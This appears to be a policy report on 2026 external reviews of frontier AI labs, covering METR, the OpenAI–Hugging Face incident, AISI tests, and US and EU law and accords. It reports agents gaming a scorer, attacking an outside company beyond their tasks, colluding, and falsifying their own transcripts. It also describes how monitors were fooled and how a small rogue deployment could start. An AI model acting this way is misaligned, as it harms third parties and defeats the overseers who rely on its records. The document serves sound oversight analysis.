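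The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read those models' chains of thought and see private information about how staff used the models. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR shared, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts about the project.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, such as rebuilding a complex program without seeing its source code. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

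Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended on the companies' monitoring, which caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In the three-week test inside Anthropic, METR's researcher posed as a hostile model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gives monitors similar notes to read. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This may soon change because Astra has better control of its written reasoning.

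METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Events at OpenAI partly matched the warning. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working together on something nobody had approved, though they belonged to an authorised evaluation, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment. METR's more reassuring finding depended on the assumption that a company would investigate actively. OpenAI's staff did look into the agents' activity on June 27, and they let the evaluation continue.

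It is not public what the four companies did with their private reports.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After the attack, OpenAI invited in Wijk and Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They published their findings on August 26 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

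The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6, after they asked how it put its data together, and again on August 15 and 16, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

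On July 8, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on these. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

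The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board while it was growing quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all on a small scale.

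These findings would help anyone decide whether to restart such an evaluation. That person would want to know whether OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks and whether its monitors relied on records that agents could alter.

According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the AI agents that did much of the investigators' analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had carried out the attack. MINT Research adds that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, and that the original two-day visit would have missed them.

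### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigation examined the agents more than the company. Finding the root cause would also require asking why OpenAI's staff did not act on the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI's technical report covers some of this, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before it came out, and checking it was outside their scope.

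OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it.

OpenAI arguably handled this well. It let outside investigators in while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice extended the visit to address gaps they had identified. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent and want companies to bring in independent researchers early.

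The reviewers also disclosed that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they worried that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. They had taken no fee, so the pressure came entirely from their reliance on future invitations. Investigators with a right of access would have had less to worry about and could have set their own dates.

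### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The report covers February to July 2026, according to a blog post on its security implications (ai.rud.is, 2026, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of the report's section on this risk on October 20 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

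This review was much smaller than the investigation at OpenAI. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. There is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request such a review, asked for this one.

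According to the contents page of its risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. If all three claims are true, the models are safe for several separate reasons, and one of those reasons could fail without causing a disaster.

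Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

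METR's agreement is only partly reassuring, because limited capability stops being a protection as soon as a model improves, whereas better safeguards can also protect people from the next model. The review covered models that Anthropic had in July, and by September 1 METR had already assessed a newer one, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release.

That pre-release assessment also had little to do with misalignment. METR (2026) looked at the model's ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

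### The UK government's hacking tests

On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already rated both Critical for their hacking ability, so the tests were an outside check on that rating.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a practice company network that AISI built. Its security design had been reviewed, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, included for comparison, failed every time.

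Twelve runs is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 less than one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also show that the network wasn't easy to break into.

AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. But the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI's definition also requires finding flaws in many well-protected systems, and the tests covered a single network. They are therefore good but not conclusive evidence for the rating.

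AISI's test results are much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI should have released the models. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but a decision to release a Critical model depends on whether those safeguards work. AISI does not say in its summary who asked for the tests, what access OpenAI provided beyond the models, or whether the company could remove anything from the results.

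The most visible response came from outside OpenAI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Did any review come early enough to delay something?

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | AISI hacking tests |
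|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (2026) | May 19 | August 26 | October 20 | December 1 |
| Reviewer | METR | METR and Redwood Research | METR | UK government institute |
| Who arranged it | METR, by agreement with four companies | OpenAI invited the investigators | Anthropic engaged METR | Not stated in AISI's summary |
| Payment | None under METR's standard policy; access and tokens from companies | None; about $400,000 in credits | Not stated; METR's standard policy is to take none | Not stated in AISI's summary |
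| Access | Internal models, their reasoning and private information on their use | Messages, files and about 1,300 transcripts | Internal version of the risk report | Models with cyber safeguards off |
| Time | Three weeks inside Anthropic; total not stated | Six days on site | Not stated | 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Company's control over the text | Could approve which non-public evidence METR shared | Could redact non-public information | Could veto or redact; did neither | Not stated in AISI's summary |
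| Main finding | Small rogue deployments plausible; large ones hard to hide | Agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool a scorer | Risk low, mainly because of limited capability | Both Astra models beat a hardened network |
| Before or after the decision | Not tied to one decision | After the shutdown; before the largest run restarted | After Anthropic's own risk assessment | After OpenAI's rating |
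| Reached the board? | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Delayed a release or training run? | No public evidence | No public evidence, though the dates allow it | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The investigation at OpenAI is the most likely of the four to have delayed something. The first visit ended on July 31, and OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on August 18. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, two days after the investigators published. The investigators had sent OpenAI private reports during the investigation, and OpenAI used their work in its own account of the incident.

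But OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the break-in itself and to Astra's test results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) likewise described the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic as responses to the summer's incidents, without crediting the investigation she had worked on. The investigation may have lengthened the pause or changed the conditions for ending it, but nobody has said so publicly.

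Some directors also likely saw the investigators' findings. OpenAI had said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident, and the committee would probably have asked for the only outside report on it. Under Anthropic's policy, every risk report goes to its board and the trust, but METR published its review more than two months after the risk report came out. Neither company appears to have confirmed that its directors read the outside reviewers' work or voted on anything because of it.

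Testing a model before release gives reviewers a chance to influence the decision, but it can miss problems that arise during development. METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before OpenAI's security tool flagged the agents' activity. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But it is right about this case, since the agents were misusing an internal server that a tester with access only to the model would never have seen.

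### Changes that did follow

METR's earlier reviews led Anthropic to change what it wrote. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the revised version Anthropic sent. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Clearer reasoning in a risk report may help whoever makes the next decision, but there is no public sign that either review affected how Anthropic used or released the model.

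METR's request for data led Anthropic to discover another break-in. Anthropic had found the three incidents it disclosed in July by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained the fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*).

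Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR hadn't yet given an opinion on anything at that point. Anthropic checked its records again because it had to hand over a complete set.

The terms of access have also improved. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it would give six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good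 Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

Better access for reviewers did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. On November 5 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it saw extensive non-public data for the work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is both a commercial and a safety reason, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

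Cotra had argued in September that a trusted reviewer's verdict is a poor substitute for public evidence at this stage. The study of how people could lose control of AI is very young, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. It is hard to tell, for example, whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. When experts disagree about what evidence means, other experts need to see it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, which strengthens her argument in this case.

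In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). This finding could directly affect a decision. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

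Twenty-five days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of its new advanced models. METR's findings may have contributed to the pause, but there is no public evidence that they did, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown before METR published them.

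## What do laws and public commitments require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that make developers of the most capable models explain how they manage severe risks. Of these, only Illinois's law requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028, and only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market. None of the laws creates a review board that can stop a training run, and neither does the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, although it promises outside auditors and board committees.

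### California: write a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

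The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and what internal governance makes sure that all this happens. The law lets each company decide how to do these things, so one developer could describe a board committee with a veto and another a single officer who reports to the chief executive. A company that seldom uses outside testers can comply by explaining when it does.

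The duty to comply still gives a review board some legal support. If a company's framework requires a committee to approve each release, skipping the committee breaks California law. The company can rewrite the framework to remove that requirement without the state's permission, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

California has considered stricter rules. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

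Under SB 53, the public sees the framework and a report on each new frontier model. For large developers, that report summarises the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use.

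SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, this information should reach Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, because he is entitled to whatever the for-profit company's directors regularly receive.

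OpenAI's directors might have learned of staff concerns about model security this way. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored such concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. But the reporting channel covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Staff may not have thought of their concerns in those terms. The directors also receive reports only quarterly. If an employee had used the channel on June 27, when the on-call staff let the cyber evaluation continue, the company could have waited until September to tell the directors, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

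SB 53 gives nobody in state government the power to halt training or a release. The attorney general can penalise a company afterwards, but a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. California negotiated a stronger power over one company, OpenAI, in a memorandum.

### Who checks what the companies disclose?

The most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

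Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the California study that first proposed "trust but verify" and now works for Anthropic. The report is therefore sympathetic to the law, which makes its call for further verification more persuasive.

SB 53 provides little outside verification. It doesn't require an auditor or place a state inspector inside companies. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI, but an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong.

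The hypothetical developer whose monitor missed most attacks through a web browser could state in its summary for the Office of Emergency Services that the monitor catches at least 95% of attacks. An official who read this would have no reason to doubt it, because the evidence against it is in test logs that the law doesn't require the company to send. The statement might even be legal, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Finding the error requires reading the logs, and SB 53 makes no one responsible for doing that.

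The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to produce it. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack under this category. But it could have argued that small falsifications didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give the state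 evidence about AI risks should clearly require a report on the most serious known incident of the year.

Vague frameworks are also hard to check. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous. Since California can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The state could counter the vagueness by setting a minimum level of detail, or an auditor could report every promise too vague to test.

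### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the duty to publish a safety framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act requires neither a review board nor an independent audit.

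New York has a new office to oversee the law, inside its Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies that know far more about their own risks than the state does. The new office could become the verifier that California lacks, but it will need staff who understand AI models, and AI companies and outside evaluators are competing for the same experts.

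The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban wouldn't have covered training, and a developer would still have made the first judgement about what was unreasonable. But a director who opposed a release could have told colleagues that releasing the model might be illegal. Under the final law, that director has to rely mainly on the company's own framework.

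Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement that neither California nor New York has. These audits could fix much of the verification problem, because an auditor who can see the logs could catch the monitor error that an official in California would miss.

How much the audits achieve will depend on who carries them out. If developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will face the same pressure that auditors in Gujarat faced under the old system.

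The scope of each audit matters as much. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework will give a good report to a company that promised little, as long as it kept those promises. Such an audit would still be useful, because nobody outside the companies regularly checks even this today. The frameworks also keep changing, so an auditor reviewing a year of decisions would have to judge each one by the version in force when it was made.

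Published audit results also need to state at least which models and decisions the auditor examined, which records the company withheld, and whether the auditor found anything seriously wrong. Readers would learn almost nothing from a one-line statement that the company passed.

Cost is not a good reason to keep the audits shallow. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind would cost at most about 0.12% of revenue for a company just large enough to need one. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle. The wait until 2028 gives auditors some time to hire and train them, but it also means that no Illinois audit will come in time to influence a 2027 release.

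An audit requirement also doesn't let anyone halt work. An auditor who finds a dangerous model still has to persuade the company or a regulator to act.

### The European Union: a regulator with power over the market

The EU's AI Act regulates models with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

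The Act itself doesn't require a review board or an outside audit. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

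The Code comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring a review board. Signatories must make someone responsible for overseeing how the company manages severe risks, and the Code suggests a committee of the board or another independent body. It divides the rest of the work much like the Three Lines Model. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information, which OpenAI's safety committee appears to lack. However, the Code doesn't give the overseers a vote on releases.

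It also requires a company to have independent outside evaluators test its model, with two main exceptions. The company may skip this if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which makes outside input optional.

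These evaluators test models but, unlike auditors, don't have to examine how the company made its decisions. The Code also mentions outside checks on the company's risk management, but only "as appropriate".

The Commission's AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Signatories normally send it a detailed report on each model by the time of release, including any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality agreements allow them to share. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

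Signatories to the Code also promise to halt a model's development, release or use unless they judge its severe risks acceptable. This promise covers training as well as release, so it is broader than anything in the state laws. But the company writes the criteria for an acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. A chief executive who wants to continue a training run can therefore comply by concluding that the risk is acceptable, although the AI Office may later ask for the reasoning.

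The Commission can reject the company's reasoning. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require safeguards, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

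This is the strongest power that any of these instruments gives to people outside the company, but it only covers the market. A recall in Europe wouldn't stop a training run in Texas or prevent the company from using the model internally. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption may not cover every accident during development, because the Code calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life. But it makes the Commission's authority uncertain over an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

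### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with executives from six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page for signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

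The accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

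On paper, this structure is better than those most of the signatories have described in their own frameworks. It includes training, and it sends the outside auditor's findings to directors, which no company appears to have confirmed doing with any of the four main outside reviews of 2026. The third layer's wording is also fairly demanding. The auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, so testing a model's hacking ability would not be enough.

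However, controls can work as intended and still be too weak, and the company decides what they are intended to do. The third layer also doesn't cover whether the chief executive was right to approve a release.

The accord doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the work to one product, and still truthfully announce that it had an outside auditor.

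The board committee's powers are just as vague. The committee must "oversee and receive reports" and ensure that the company deals with problems, but the accord doesn't mention halting anything. A committee could reasonably argue that it can't ensure a problem is fixed unless it can stop work until then. Management could reply that the accord requires only that the company fix the problem eventually. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt releases.

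None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or send it to the government. Duball reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord depends on outsiders doing so.

### The deadlines announced in December

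The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

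The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, receive the report in 2028, and still meet every deadline in the pledges.

The dates are also in an awkward order. Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may agree on the scope before either side knows what the auditor will check against. The first committee meetings also come too early. Few auditors could finish by late January, so the directors will probably have little to go on except management's account. A second meeting after the auditor reports would be more useful, but the companies haven't set a date for one.

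The companies may also have scaled back their promise of an internal team. In September they promised a team that would check whether the controls work, which is close to internal audit, but by December the team's job was to "monitor model safety", a promise they could probably satisfy by pointing to staff they already have.

No signatory appears to have named an auditor or a board committee for the accord yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have the least left to do. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee and agreements with four outside assessors, though the committee belongs to the nonprofit and shares most of its members with the business's board. Anthropic has METR staff working inside the company, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a board committee, so Anthropic would need to designate one, and the directors the trust elected would be obvious members. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent,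 already have audit committees that could take on the work, but those directors would need to learn about frontier models. Zuckerberg's control of Meta would remain a problem whoever sat on its committee.

The task force can't compel any of this because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The president still has informal influence over companies that want government contracts and favourable policy. That influence may be enough to get an auditor hired, but it is a poor way to ensure that the auditor sees the right records.

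The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Zuckerberg called it "a start". But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse.

A company could make its pledge binding without waiting for Congress by writing the auditor, the committee and a completion date into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then fine it for failing to comply. The penalty would be small and the company could later rewrite the framework, but it would have to do so publicly and give reasons.

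| Instrument | Review board required? | Outside audit required? | Who sees the result | New power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No; companies must describe their internal governance | No; companies must describe how they use third parties | Public sees frameworks and model reports; the state gets summaries on internal use | None; penalties up to $1 million per violation |
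| New York RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | No | No | Public sees frameworks; the state gets incident reports | None; the final law dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027; audits from 2028) | The audit duty doesn't create one | Yes, every year | No audit results until 2028 | The audit duty doesn't create one |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | No | No, but the Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | The Commission | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
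| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Someone must oversee risk; a board committee qualifies | Outside model tests, with exceptions; audits of the company "as appropriate" | AI Office sees full reports; public sometimes sees summaries | None for outsiders; companies promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| White House accord (voluntary; first deadlines December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027) | Yes, an independent board committee | Yes, but with no completion date | The board committee | None stated |

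## Should the power to halt lie outside the company?

No American AI law lets an official stop a training run, so that decision belongs to the developer. Some of the people who run these companies now want to change this. The argument for giving an outside body the power to halt work has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people who had no part in it.
2. Competition punishes a company that halts alone.
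3. Insiders cannot judge their own work impartially.
4. An outside body could judge well enough and fast enough.

The conclusion needs all four. However biased a company's managers are, handing the decision to outsiders helps only if the outsiders would decide better.

### The people who bear the harm

Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's hacking evaluation, and its users had even less say. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) argued for the general principle that society should manage frontier risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone".

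But a halt also affects people who have no say in it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many patients would die because of a year's delay. Letting third parties sue for damages is another way the law can protect them.

The point about patients is a reason to weigh both kinds of harm. A company is badly placed to do this because it earns the revenue from an early release and may pay for little of the damage. Lawsuits can compensate a firm such as Hugging Face, but they can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth. This premise is therefore sound for severe harm, but it doesn't justify outside control of decisions about ordinary faults.

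### What it costs to halt alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that six weeks is a lot in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause for much the same reason.

However, companies halted work on their own several times in 2026. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and a pause in releases. Amodei also believes that caution can benefit a company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had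 turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then became more interested in the practice.

These examples show that a company can withstand a short halt at a time it chooses, but they provide little evidence about a long one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August pauses probably overlapped, so neither company faced the full disadvantage of stopping alone, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of how a halt affects a company. No leading developer is known to have stopped for six months while its competitors carried on.

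Even if competition punishes a company that halts alone, an outside power to halt solves the problem only if it also covers the company's competitors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. A US agency has no authority over Chinese developers, so it couldn't settle this disagreement, but it could stop American companies from using one another as an excuse not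 to halt.

### Can insiders judge their own work?

Amodei has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies took the same view in a September letter to Senate leaders, where they asked for safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The events at OpenAI are better evidence than either statement, because its staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert in June, then restarted such evaluations too soon in July.

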